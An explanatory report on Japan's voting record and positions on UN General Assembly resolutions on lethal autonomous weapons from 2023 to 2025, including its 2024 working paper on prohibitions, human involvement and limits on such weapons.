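# Japan's votes and submissions on UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons

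## What were states voting on, and where are autonomous weapons discussed?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapons. The UN General Assembly in New York adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 and its second a year later. Japan voted for both. It also argues that the rules should be made in Geneva, where any one party to the convention can block a decision, and that they need not be legally binding. How far Japan's votes committed it depends on what the resolutions contain and how the two forums work.

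### Weapons without an agreed definition

A loitering munition makes a plain example. It is a drone with a warhead inside, and it waits around a set area until a target turns up, then attacks it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA, in its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), notes that the target may come either from an operator on the ground or from sensors on board. If the operator finds it, a person has decided what to destroy. If the sensors find it, the people who launched the munition decided where it would wait, and the choice of this truck over that one fell to the machine. The second case is the one that worries governments. (Many documents, including the two resolutions, also use the wider name "autonomous weapons systems", or AWS, which leaves out "lethal".)

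Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. A landmine operates on its own once someone has armed it, and loitering munitions date from the 1980s. Some missile defences can already detect and engage targets autonomously. AI widens what such systems can do because it lets a weapon work from patterns in data instead of a fixed list of conditions.

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS, which matters because a rule applies only to the weapons its definition covers. A broad definition would include equipment that armies have owned for decades, while a narrow one might cover only machines that nobody has built, so its supporters would not have to give up any weapons they have. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe the dispute in Geneva in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's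 yearbook. Russia wanted to discuss future weapons with "advanced" AI and leave existing ones alone. At a late-night session in August 2019, its delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, since many weapons already in use have it. India suggested that the test should be whether a weapon can learn by itself or redefine its own mission, which Costa Rica and Peru thought far too restrictive.

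By December 2025, negotiators had a provisional description of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft of the Geneva expert group (the GGE on LAWS), describes it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group added the usual caveat that nothing in the draft had consensus until everything did. States therefore voted in 2023 and 2024 without an agreed definition of these weapons.

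### The convention in Geneva

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the convention itself contains only general provisions, such as how to join and how to add to it. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. A country does not have to accept all five. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, dated March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention but only 99 to the protocol on leftover munitions.

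Any party may propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The parties set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, is one of the outcomes states have proposed.

The obstacle is that the CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party formally objects. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, complains that one state can therefore block a proposal that all the others support. The rule can also block minor decisions. In November 2023, the parties could not confirm their own rules of procedure because they had no consensus on them, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023).

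The convention also has fewer members than the UN, with 128 states against 193. Countries outside it may attend the talks on autonomous weapons and speak, but only parties take part in decisions. However, China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are all parties, so the talks include the main military powers, and each of them can block a decision.

### From informal meetings to a mandate for 2026

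The Geneva talks began after Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The CCW's parties agreed that year to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014, and UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists two more, in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Its initial task was only to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that the parties deliberately left the mandate vague because, after three years of meetings, they still disagreed about what the problem was.

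The GGE is best known for its 11 guiding principles. The group agreed on ten in 2018 and added one in 2019. The CCW's parties adopted the full list that November "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the principles are not binding.

Much of the list applies existing law to the new technology. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. States should also consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and should assess risks during design and testing.

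A few of the principles are meant to reassure states that fear overregulation. Under them, policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology or treat the weapons as people, and states should consider how the technology might help armies comply with IHL. The last principle describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the issue. That wording supports the case for keeping the subject in Geneva but does not rule out other forums.

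Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. The principle does not specify how much interaction is needed, or at what stage. Most states preferred the term "human control", but the United States objected to it and had it removed as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report. Other delegations suggested substitutes, including "human involvement", the general term Japan uses.

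After that the group slowed down. It met for 20 days in 2021 and adopted no substantive report. In 2023 it agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and that states should, when necessary, limit the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their operations. UNODA calls this the "two-tiered approach", which prohibits weapons that cannot be lawful and regulates the rest. The first tier adds less than it seems to, since using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already illegal.

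In November 2023, a few weeks before the General Assembly's first resolution, the parties gave the GGE the more ambitious job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration with no legal force, so the wording let states work on the content while still disagreeing about the form. The group was to meet for ten days a year, work by consensus and report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2026, preferably finishing before the end of 2025. Its Dutch chair said in a briefing, published as the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that the GGE had never before had a three-year mandate.

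The group missed the preferred date but met the final one. By September 2026 it had reached consensus on a set of elements but had not settled their legal nature, according to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting that month. In November, the Review Conference agreed on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, according to a Swiss foreign ministry statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The conference also left open whether the instrument would be binding, CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

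### The General Assembly and its two resolutions

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, a majority carries a resolution, and no state has a veto. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where all members also sit, and then to the full Assembly. The resolutions do not oblige states to do anything about their weapons, but the Assembly can use them to order a report from the Secretary-General, convene meetings, or open negotiations on a treaty, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A treaty made that way binds only the countries that join it.

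Austria put forward both resolutions on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted the first, resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), on 22 December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. Its preamble affirms that international law applies to these weapons and expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to armed groups. It also acknowledges that new technologies could help to protect civilians.

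Governments that voted yes were agreeing to a survey of views. In the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the problem, "in particular through" the GGE, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them the following year. It also asked that an annex include the views of international organizations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and it put the subject on the agenda for its next session.

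The UN General Assembly adopted the second resolution, 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), on 2 December 2024 with 166 votes in favour. Members took note of the Secretary-General's report and went further than in the first resolution by deciding to hold two days of "open informal consultations" on the report in New York in 2025. Every UN member, observer states, international and regional organizations, the Red Cross and civil society could take part.

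The consultations were to support the mandate of the GGE in Geneva and, if possible, take place after one of the group's sessions. The GGE's chair would attend to brief members on the group's progress. The Assembly also called on the GGE to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025, and encouraged countries outside the CCW to join the convention and attend the group's sessions as observers.

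States that hoped for treaty talks in New York could also find support in the text, and could see the two days of consultations as a start. The consultations could take up matters that the GGE had not discussed in detail. The preamble noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a legally binding instrument, and reaffirmed the Assembly's role in peace and security, with its "near universal membership".

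However, neither resolution opened such talks. Human Rights Watch says the second didn't because of vigorous opposition from a small number of states, notably the United States. A country could therefore vote for both resolutions and still insist, without contradiction, that the rules should be made in Geneva.

### What Japan had said before the first vote

Japan had by then been taking positions on the subject for several years. In March 2019 its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Nobushige Takamizawa, told the GGE that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to, as the Associated Press reported in *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). Because there is no agreed definition of "fully autonomous", the pledge covers whatever weapons Japan considers fully autonomous. In the same speech, Takamizawa said autonomous systems under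 human oversight could have benefits such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage.

Three years later Japan joined Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in submitting *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) to the GGE. Some of its language is firm. For example, states must not design these weapons to attack civilians or to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive relative to the military gain. It also lists good practices such as legal reviews, realistic testing and operator training. But the proposal was not a draft treaty. Under its closing section, the CCW's parties would only "intend to" implement the principles in their national systems, "as appropriate", and keep them under review.

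Japan had stated its preference for Geneva by October 2022. In Japan's statement to the First Committee (2022), its delegation said it was beneficial to continue the discussion "step-by-step within the CCW framework" and promised to contribute to international rule-making.

During the same debate, Japan joined the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) of 70 states, including the United States as well as Austria and Mexico, which had both pressed for ethical limits in Geneva. The signatories backed the two-tiered approach and said that humans must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" over the use of weapons. They recognized the importance of "internationally agreed rules and limits" without saying whether these should be binding. They also acknowledged that it had "proven difficult" to turn the CCW's discussions into concrete results, and urged the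 convention's parties, "together with all UN Member States", to intensify their work.

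## How did Japan vote in 2023 and 2024, and has its vote changed since?

Japan voted for both the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. The committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs in 2023 and 19 in 2024, and Japan voted to keep all of them, unlike most of its closest partners on the subject. Japan's votes since then are less certain, though its position seems unlikely to have changed.

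### The first resolution, 2023

The First Committee voted on Austria's draft, L.56, on 1 November 2023. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the official record of the speeches and votes. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

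Before voting on a whole draft, the committee votes on any paragraph that a state has singled out, and a majority decides whether the paragraph stays in. A government can therefore object to one passage and still support the resolution. In 2023 the committee held votes of this kind on preambular paragraphs 1, 3, 4 and 6 to 9, and on all four operative paragraphs. Japan voted yes each time, including on preambular paragraph 1, which affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. (Only India voted against that one, with 12 abstentions.)

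No paragraph came close to being rejected. Operative paragraph 2, the request for the Secretary-General's report, had the most abstentions (16) and the most practical effect.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Japan again voted yes. The yes vote fell from 164 in the committee to 152 almost entirely because thirteen states that had voted yes in the committee, including the Bahamas, Liberia and Sierra Leone, did not vote in the Assembly. Madagascar and South Sudan went from yes to abstaining, while Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in November, voted yes. No state went from yes to no, and Niger went from no to abstaining.

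According to the UN General Assembly's roll call, 26 of the 193 members did not vote, compared with nine a year later. The earlier vote fell on the last Friday before Christmas, which may explain some of the absences.

### What Japan said about its vote

Japan explained its 2023 vote after the committee adopted the draft. Its delegate, Mr. Namekawa, welcomed the text and Austria's leadership on it. Most of his statement was about the GGE in Geneva, which he said "remains the most appropriate forum for international rule-making". He praised the group's 2023 report, particularly its consensus on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and said he hoped the CCW's parties would give the group a stronger mandate later that month.

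Japan wanted the Secretary-General to use the new report to "provide new inputs to the ongoing discussions" under the CCW. On that reading, the report had the modest purpose of informing the GGE's work.

Japan also promoted the draft articles, a proposal on autonomous weapons. It had submitted them to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Poland joined later. The US delegate said the articles were meant to clarify how the rules of IHL apply to these weapons and to set out measures to implement those rules. Japan called the articles "one of the best foundations" for further work, and the United States and Australia each called them "the best vehicle" for progress.

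That difference is small, but the three statements differ more in other ways. The United States and Australia both said that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and that they did not support a parallel process outside the CCW. Both also thought the draft resolution could have been better. Japan's statement contains none of these three points. Its silence about a treaty means little, since it clearly preferred Geneva, but it expressed that preference in friendlier terms.

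South Korea was warier but voted yes, calling the GGE the "central and unique forum" and warning against setting an arbitrary deadline. Poland also voted yes, because it thought the draft tied the subject to the GGE "in a satisfactory manner". The Polish delegate said other forums often lacked the technical and diplomatic capacity to deal with the subject. Poland had earlier abstained on three of the preambular paragraphs.

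### The same preference for Geneva, but different votes

Several states that did not vote yes made much the same case for the CCW as Japan did, but they disagreed with Japan about whether a report in New York would help the Geneva talks or compete with them.

Russia was sure that the draft would compete with the GGE. Its delegate said the draft's language showed an intention to move the discussion to the United Nations, and called the GGE the "only and best forum". India voted no because it thought parallel mandates would duplicate effort. It also disliked the reference to regional stability, saying states had not agreed on the concept. China abstained, partly because it expected new discussions in the Assembly to harm the existing ones, and partly because the draft did not clearly distinguish "lethal autonomous weapons systems" from the wider category of "autonomous weapons systems". Israel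 also objected to dropping "lethal". Türkiye appreciated amendments that put more emphasis on the CCW, but still saw a risk of a competing process and abstained.

States on the other side thought the GGE could benefit from outside input. Australia said that a report could lend "additional impetus" to the Geneva talks by drawing in more views. Brazil, which had chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, similarly cited "fresher views coming from a wider audience".

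South Africa voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the request for a report, because the CCW's parties had already made their views known and the report would cost money.

Events at first supported Japan's side of this argument. Within weeks of the committee's vote, Russia joined the consensus on the GGE's new mandate, so the resolution had plainly not wrecked the Geneva talks. But the second resolution, a year later, showed that Russia had some reason to be suspicious about where the subject was heading.

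Governments that prefer Geneva also disagree about what the talks there should produce. Russia opposed any treaty or moratorium and argued that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. China said it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons once conditions were right. Pakistan, which voted yes, wanted a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations.

### The second resolution, 2024

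Japan voted for the 2024 draft, L.77, in both the First Committee and the General Assembly. It did not sponsor the draft, and neither did any of its six partners on the draft articles. L.77 was harder for supporters of the Geneva talks to back because it provided for consultations in New York, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) describes as "a new forum under UN auspices". The First Committee adopted the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it both times.

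The committee's report, the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2024), gives the votes on the 19 separate paragraphs. Japan voted for all five paragraphs on the New York consultations (operative paragraphs 7 to 11), which were among the most contested. Each drew 18 to 20 abstentions and three or four votes against.

| State | 2023 draft, committee | 2024 draft, committee | Paragraphs 7 to 11 of the 2024 draft |
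|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | No |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes on 8, 10 and 11; abstained on 7 and 9 |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
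| Russia | No | No | No |

The seven states behind the draft articles agreed on what the GGE should be working on, but they therefore split three ways on whether to support two days of meetings in New York. Poland's vote follows from what it said in 2023, when it accepted the first resolution because the text kept the subject tied to the GGE. It evidently thought that the second no longer did so well enough. Japan had also said that the GGE was the most appropriate forum, but it voted the other way. The most likely reason is that Japan did not see the informal consultations as competing with the GGE, since they were meant to support its mandate.

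Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine did the same as Poland, voting for the first resolution and abstaining on the second. India moved in the opposite direction, from a no to an abstention. It also supported 15 of the 19 paragraphs voted on separately, up from one of 11 the year before.

The committee held 30 separate votes on paragraphs of these drafts in 2023 and 2024. Japan and the United States differed on only one, the thirteenth paragraph of the preamble in 2024. Japan and the United Kingdom voted yes on it. The United States, Australia, Canada and South Korea abstained, and Poland voted against. Of the seven partners, only Japan and the United Kingdom voted yes on all 30.

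The Assembly voted on the same 19 paragraphs in December and kept them all, with totals close to the committee's. Operative paragraph 9 drew the most abstentions, with 134 votes in favour, 3 against and 21 abstentions.

Japan gave no explanation of its own for its 2024 vote. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the committee, lists ten speakers on the draft in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). They include India, China, South Africa, France and the United States, which spoke "on behalf of a group of states". The list does not name the members of that group. Japan may well have been one of them, given how closely the two countries had voted, but this is a guess. Japan did explain its votes on five other drafts that session, including two on nuclear weapons.

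### The third resolution, 2025

Austria submitted another draft, L.41, in 2025. The committee adopted it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

In some ways this text was easier for a supporter of the Geneva talks to accept than the one before it. The Assembly did not order any more New York consultations after those of May 2025, which 96 states attended. It only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", with no set form. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published by a campaign that wants a treaty, calls that omission unfortunate and the whole resolution "a modest approach". The Assembly's main request was for the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".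 That phrase goes further than the earlier resolutions, but it leaves open whether the result would be binding.

Japan was not among the 31 sponsors. The totals do not show how each state voted, but only six states voted against the resolution and seven abstained. Unless Japan was one of those 13 or did not vote, it voted yes. Japan had supported the more demanding 2024 text, so a yes vote is by far the most likely, but this is an inference. Japan's vote in the 2026 session is also uncertain.

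Whether Japan still voted with the United States is harder to judge, because the United States and Russia opposed two related drafts on military AI that the committee approved that autumn, on the same day as L.41 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

One of the two, on military AI and international security, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United Nations names the states that voted no or abstained, and Japan is not among them, so the two allies voted differently on that resolution. This makes it plausible that the United States also voted no on 80/57, but does not establish it, since a government can oppose a resolution on military AI in general and accept one on autonomous weapons.

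### What a yes vote committed Japan to

Japan agreed to a report, an agenda item and two days of talks, but not to support a treaty or accept negotiations in New York. It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument without joining them.

The votes had some political weight. Japan agreed that international law applies to these weapons and that the problem is urgent, so it would now struggle to argue that nothing needs to be done. Russia can still argue that because it voted no, and it holds that existing law does not need to be updated for autonomous weapons. Japan remained free to argue for a declaration or a set of guidelines.

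States with very different positions on regulating autonomous weapons voted yes alongside Japan in 2023. Egypt voted for the first resolution because it wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it blamed the slow pace in Geneva on states that believed they could keep their dominance in the technology. The United States voted for the same text but said it was too early to negotiate any treaty.

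For this reason, the large totals are poor evidence of support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots writes of a "clear desire of the majority" to launch treaty negotiations urgently. Such a majority may exist, but these votes cannot prove it. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on its draft text, whereas 156 voted for Austria's resolution two months later.

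## What did Japan tell the Secretary-General in 2024?

Japan's working paper of 24 May 2024 is much more specific than its votes about what it thinks the rules should contain. It says that states must not permit weapons that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, or lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". It would allow other weapons, with limits. Japan words the second ban so narrowly that it may not cover any weapon an army would want to buy, although it sounds like the larger commitment.

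Japan (2024) wrote the paper for both the Secretary-General and the GGE in Geneva. It takes up the GGE's main topics one by one.

### A description instead of a definition

Japan describes the weapons at issue as those that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets "with lethal force" without further action by an operator. It took this description from *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which it wrote with Australia, Canada, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

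Under this fairly broad description, a weapon counts as autonomous if nobody intervenes after activation, even if a person chose the area, the time and the kind of target.

The word "lethal" narrows the scope somewhat. Article 36 (2023), a British group that campaigns on weapons, objects to the word because any weapon can kill, so lethality doesn't distinguish some weapons from others. Even Australia, which co-wrote the draft articles, told the Secretary-General that it preferred to leave the word out because international humanitarian law also regulates non-lethal effects. Australia's position is reported in *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

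Japan doesn't want to wait for an agreed definition. Autonomy is a matter of degree and the technology keeps changing, so it would be hard to base prohibitions on the degree of autonomy alone. Japan also wants states to discuss weapons rather than technologies, because it fears that rules aimed at a technology would discourage civilian innovation. It would have the GGE start by asking which functions make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, which ones need restrictions, and what precautions would help.

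This is a sensible way to keep the talks moving, and some supporters of a treaty agree. Luxembourg, which wants a new CCW protocol, also said negotiations could begin without a common definition, in a reply the UN General Assembly published alongside Japan's. But this only postpones the problem, because any eventual rule has to identify the weapons it covers. Japan's own ban depends on terms Japan leaves undefined.

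### The two prohibitions

Japan would ban weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law (IHL). These are weapons that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use, such as those designed to target civilians. Using them is already illegal, but Japan would also rule out developing them.

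The other ban covers lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Japan adds that these weapons "do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and "cannot be operated within a responsible chain of human command and control".

A weapon can fit Japan's working description and still fall well outside this ban, because the description requires only that nobody intervenes after activation, while the ban applies only to weapons with no human involvement at all. Japan also says that states should consider human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle. On that view, a drone has had substantial human involvement if engineers tested it, an officer assigned it to an area and a soldier launched it.

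The "and" may narrow the ban further. If Japan means its three phrases as separate conditions, the ban covers only weapons that meet all of them. A weapon that an army could place under a chain of command would then fall outside the ban, even if nobody exercised any judgment over its targets. The last two phrases could instead just explain what it means to have no human involvement, but Japan introduces the list as "conditions", which favours the first reading. "Cannot" also makes the conditions harder to meet, because it concerns what a weapon is capable of, not how an army actually uses it.

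Japan repeated its pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It could keep that pledge and still build a weapon that picks its own targets, if it put an officer in charge of the weapon. Arab News' *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a Jiji Press story, omitted the condition about human involvement and reported that Japan had no intention of developing LAWS.

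### Does this go beyond existing law?

Japan concedes that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement, but it argues that complying with IHL requires it. Without human involvement, a weapon may not do what its users intend and may harm civilians unexpectedly. It may also be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for an attack. Japan adds that IHL places duties on the parties to a conflict rather than on machines.

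Other governments disagree about this step. Australia told the Secretary-General that IHL has "no express" requirement of human control, and it opposes such a standard. Brazil found an implicit requirement in the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Japan, like Australia, starts from the lack of an express requirement, but its conclusion is closer to Brazil's, though it uses a looser term than Brazil's "meaningful human control".

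Japan argued that, at least at present, weapons without human involvement have "not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL". Better technology would weaken this argument about reliability, but not Japan's argument about responsibility. If nobody had commanded an attack, nobody would be answerable for it, even if the weapon were perfectly accurate.

Japan's 2024 submission went a little further than the draft articles it had jointly proposed in 2023, because it treated the absence of human involvement as grounds for prohibition in itself. None of the seven articles mentions human involvement. The closest equivalent is in Article 1, which bars states from designing autonomous weapons to carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible. Article 1 also contains much the same bans on designing weapons to harm civilians as the principles that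 Japan and its partners proposed in 2022.

Japan's ban on weapons that exclude human judgement probably went no further than existing law. An annex to the articles repeats the GGE's 2019 conclusion that human judgement is "essential" for using these weapons lawfully. If so, a weapon that excludes it is already unlawful, and the ban only makes that explicit. Japan seems to agree. Right after listing the two bans, it divides all weapons into those that cannot comply with IHL and the rest, with no separate category for weapons that could comply but that states should prohibit anyway.

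A ban of this kind could still be useful, because a government that doubts whether IHL requires human judgement would be accepting a new obligation. The draft articles themselves could not have that legal effect, because under Article 7 they create no legal obligation.

### Limits on other weapons

For all other systems, Japan wants restrictions or measures to reduce risk. It considers limits on the types of target a weapon can engage, and on the duration, area and scale of its operation, "particularly important". Mechanisms that make a weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself would help enforce those limits. Japan also wants the weapons' effects to be more predictable and reliable, which it calls a prerequisite for human judgment.

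The submission refers readers to the draft articles for details, which connect the limits to a commander's legal duties. Under Article 4, a commander must not order an attack after concluding that the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The commander should consider which civilians and military targets are likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating, and how well it can distinguish between them. A commander cannot make this assessment for a weapon without such limits. Article 5 adds possible precautions, such as moving the operation to a quieter hour, warning people to stay away, or monitoring the weapon.

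Neither document contains any numbers. A commander who let a weapon operate for a week across a whole province would have set a limit, though probably not one that satisfied the duty to avoid excessive harm.

Some states asked for much stricter limits than Japan did. The proposals in the Secretary-General's report include requiring human approval for every decision to use force and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Kiribati endorsed the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. Japan's paper contains none of these, so under its proposals an autonomous weapon could attack soldiers without anyone approving the strike.

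### An illustration

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over a ten-kilometre stretch of road for two hours. It attacks only tanks and deactivates itself when the time is up. The commander has studied the test results and recent surveillance, expects no civilians there, and is accountable for what happens. Nobody approves the strike itself. This munition fits Japan's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon, but Japan would not prohibit it, because the army has restricted it in the ways Japan recommends.

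Suppose a computer launches the same munition whenever a sensor picks up movement. No commander has chosen the area or time, or knows what is there. This is about as close to "completely without human involvement" as a real weapon is likely to get. But the munition *can* operate within a chain of command, as it did over the road, so Japan's ban, read literally, does not apply. The ban might apply if the launching computer counts as part of the weapon system.

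The launch would probably still be illegal, since nobody took precautions or weighed the harm to civilians. Japan similarly wants states to consider whether an act was illegal separately from whether the weapon is illegal, when an army may have broken the law using a weapon that allows for human involvement and lawful use. That is reasonable, but it means much of what people fear from autonomous weapons would count as misuse of a permitted weapon.

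Luxembourg's wording would deal with the second launch more easily because its prohibition depends on what people did rather than on what the munition can do. It would prohibit systems that escape human control and for which no responsible chain of command has set precise limits on the mission.

### Human involvement and responsibility

Japan deliberately leaves the term "human involvement" loosely defined. It notes that governments also refer to human control, judgment and supervision, and use each term in several senses. What counts as "meaningful" involvement may vary with the weapon, the situation and future technology. Japan wants states to agree first that weapons must remain "human-centric" and reflect human intentions, and then to work out practical measures by exchanging best practices.

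Japan considers it most important that commanders and operators can make a weapon do what they intend. They need enough information about the weapon and a real opportunity to exercise judgment. Japan adds that human involvement helps prevent or correct malfunctions and "out-of-control behavior".

Japan does not say in its submission whether a commander must be able to call a weapon back. Luxembourg addresses this and asks for a "kill switch". Armies could interpret "appropriate" human judgment very differently on this point.

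On accountability, Japan mostly relies on what the GGE has already agreed: states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, and the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey the law. Under Article 6 of the draft articles, which is more practical, states should train their forces in IHL, have domestic laws to hold those forces accountable, and set up internal channels for reporting and investigating incidents. The weapons should also have controls that operators can readily understand.

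### Testing, training and legal review

Japan wants armies to match their precautions to the risk. It emphasizes reducing bias, monitoring weapons whose capabilities change through self-learning, building in safeguards and educating the people who use AI. These measures are meant to prevent unintended engagements, which include attacks on civilians and attacks with no military purpose. At home, Japan promises rigorous testing, transparent and verifiable systems, and training for commanders and operators. It also wants governments to share good practices as far as military secrecy allows.

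Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Japan considers these reviews important for autonomous weapons but points out that each country decides how to conduct them. It suggests only that states share guidelines.

Governments would therefore be reviewing their own weapons. The Secretary-General's report notes that states do not have to publish the results of their reviews, and that unpredictable weapons are hard to review. It also records the view that reviews are not enough without specific rules.

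### Benefits, and military AI in general

Japan thinks that weapons with some autonomous functions can be good for security, provided that people remain involved. It says they can reduce human error, improve compliance with international humanitarian law, and save labour and manpower. The savings are easy to believe, but Japan provides no evidence for the claim about errors, and it needs some. Whether these weapons reduce error presumably depends on the weapon and the surroundings.

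Japan also wants to keep LAWS separate from the wider debate on military AI. Armies already use AI lawfully in existing weapons and decision-support tools, and Japan does not want prohibitions written for LAWS extended to those uses.

A second submission, on military AI outside LAWS, suggests what Japan wants to protect. Japan (2025) lists seven fields in which its defence ministry is concentrating on AI, including command and control, unmanned assets, and "detection and identification of targets". It adds that AI should support human decisions and that human involvement is "essential". But target recognition and an unmanned aircraft are also two of the main components of an autonomous weapon. Japan's position permits them if a person is involved between the detection and the attack, so the clarity of that limit depends on how clearly "human involvement" is defined.

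### The Secretary-General's report

António Guterres's report, A/79/88, came out on 6 August 2024. Counts of the replies vary. Automated Decision Research counted 91, including 58 from states, groups of states and international organizations. Of those 58, 49 came from individual states. The report's annex has individual replies from only 42 UN members and the State of Palestine, because the UN posted later replies online. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, put the number of states at 73. That matches the number of UN members that replied alone, joined one of two group texts, or belong to the European Union, which sent its own reply.

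The summary in the UN General Assembly document uses phrases like "several States" and "the view was expressed" rather than attributing views to particular countries. It includes some of Japan's points, such as more efficient use of labour and limits on targets, duration and area. Other governments had made similar points, so Japan's influence on the summary is impossible to measure.

The annex carries a shortened version of Japan's paper. It omits the references to the draft articles, the concession that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement, and the words "at least in the present moment". Anyone who reads only the annex will therefore think Japan objects to these weapons more firmly than it does.

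Japan asked for effective rules that need not be legally binding, which put it in a minority. Automated Decision Research counted 35 of the 58 submissions as clearly supporting a legally binding instrument, and 47 as supporting some form of prohibitions or regulations. Some submissions represent many governments, so these are not counts of states. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

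Guterres sided with them, repeating his call for states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit LAWS "that function without human control or oversight" and that cannot comply with IHL, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. As in Japan's submission, the "and" leaves unclear whether a weapon must meet both conditions to be prohibited, but the rest of his conclusions point to a much wider ban. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "morally repugnant" and described the autonomous targeting of humans as a line that "must not be crossed", whereas Japan did not rule out such targeting of soldiers.

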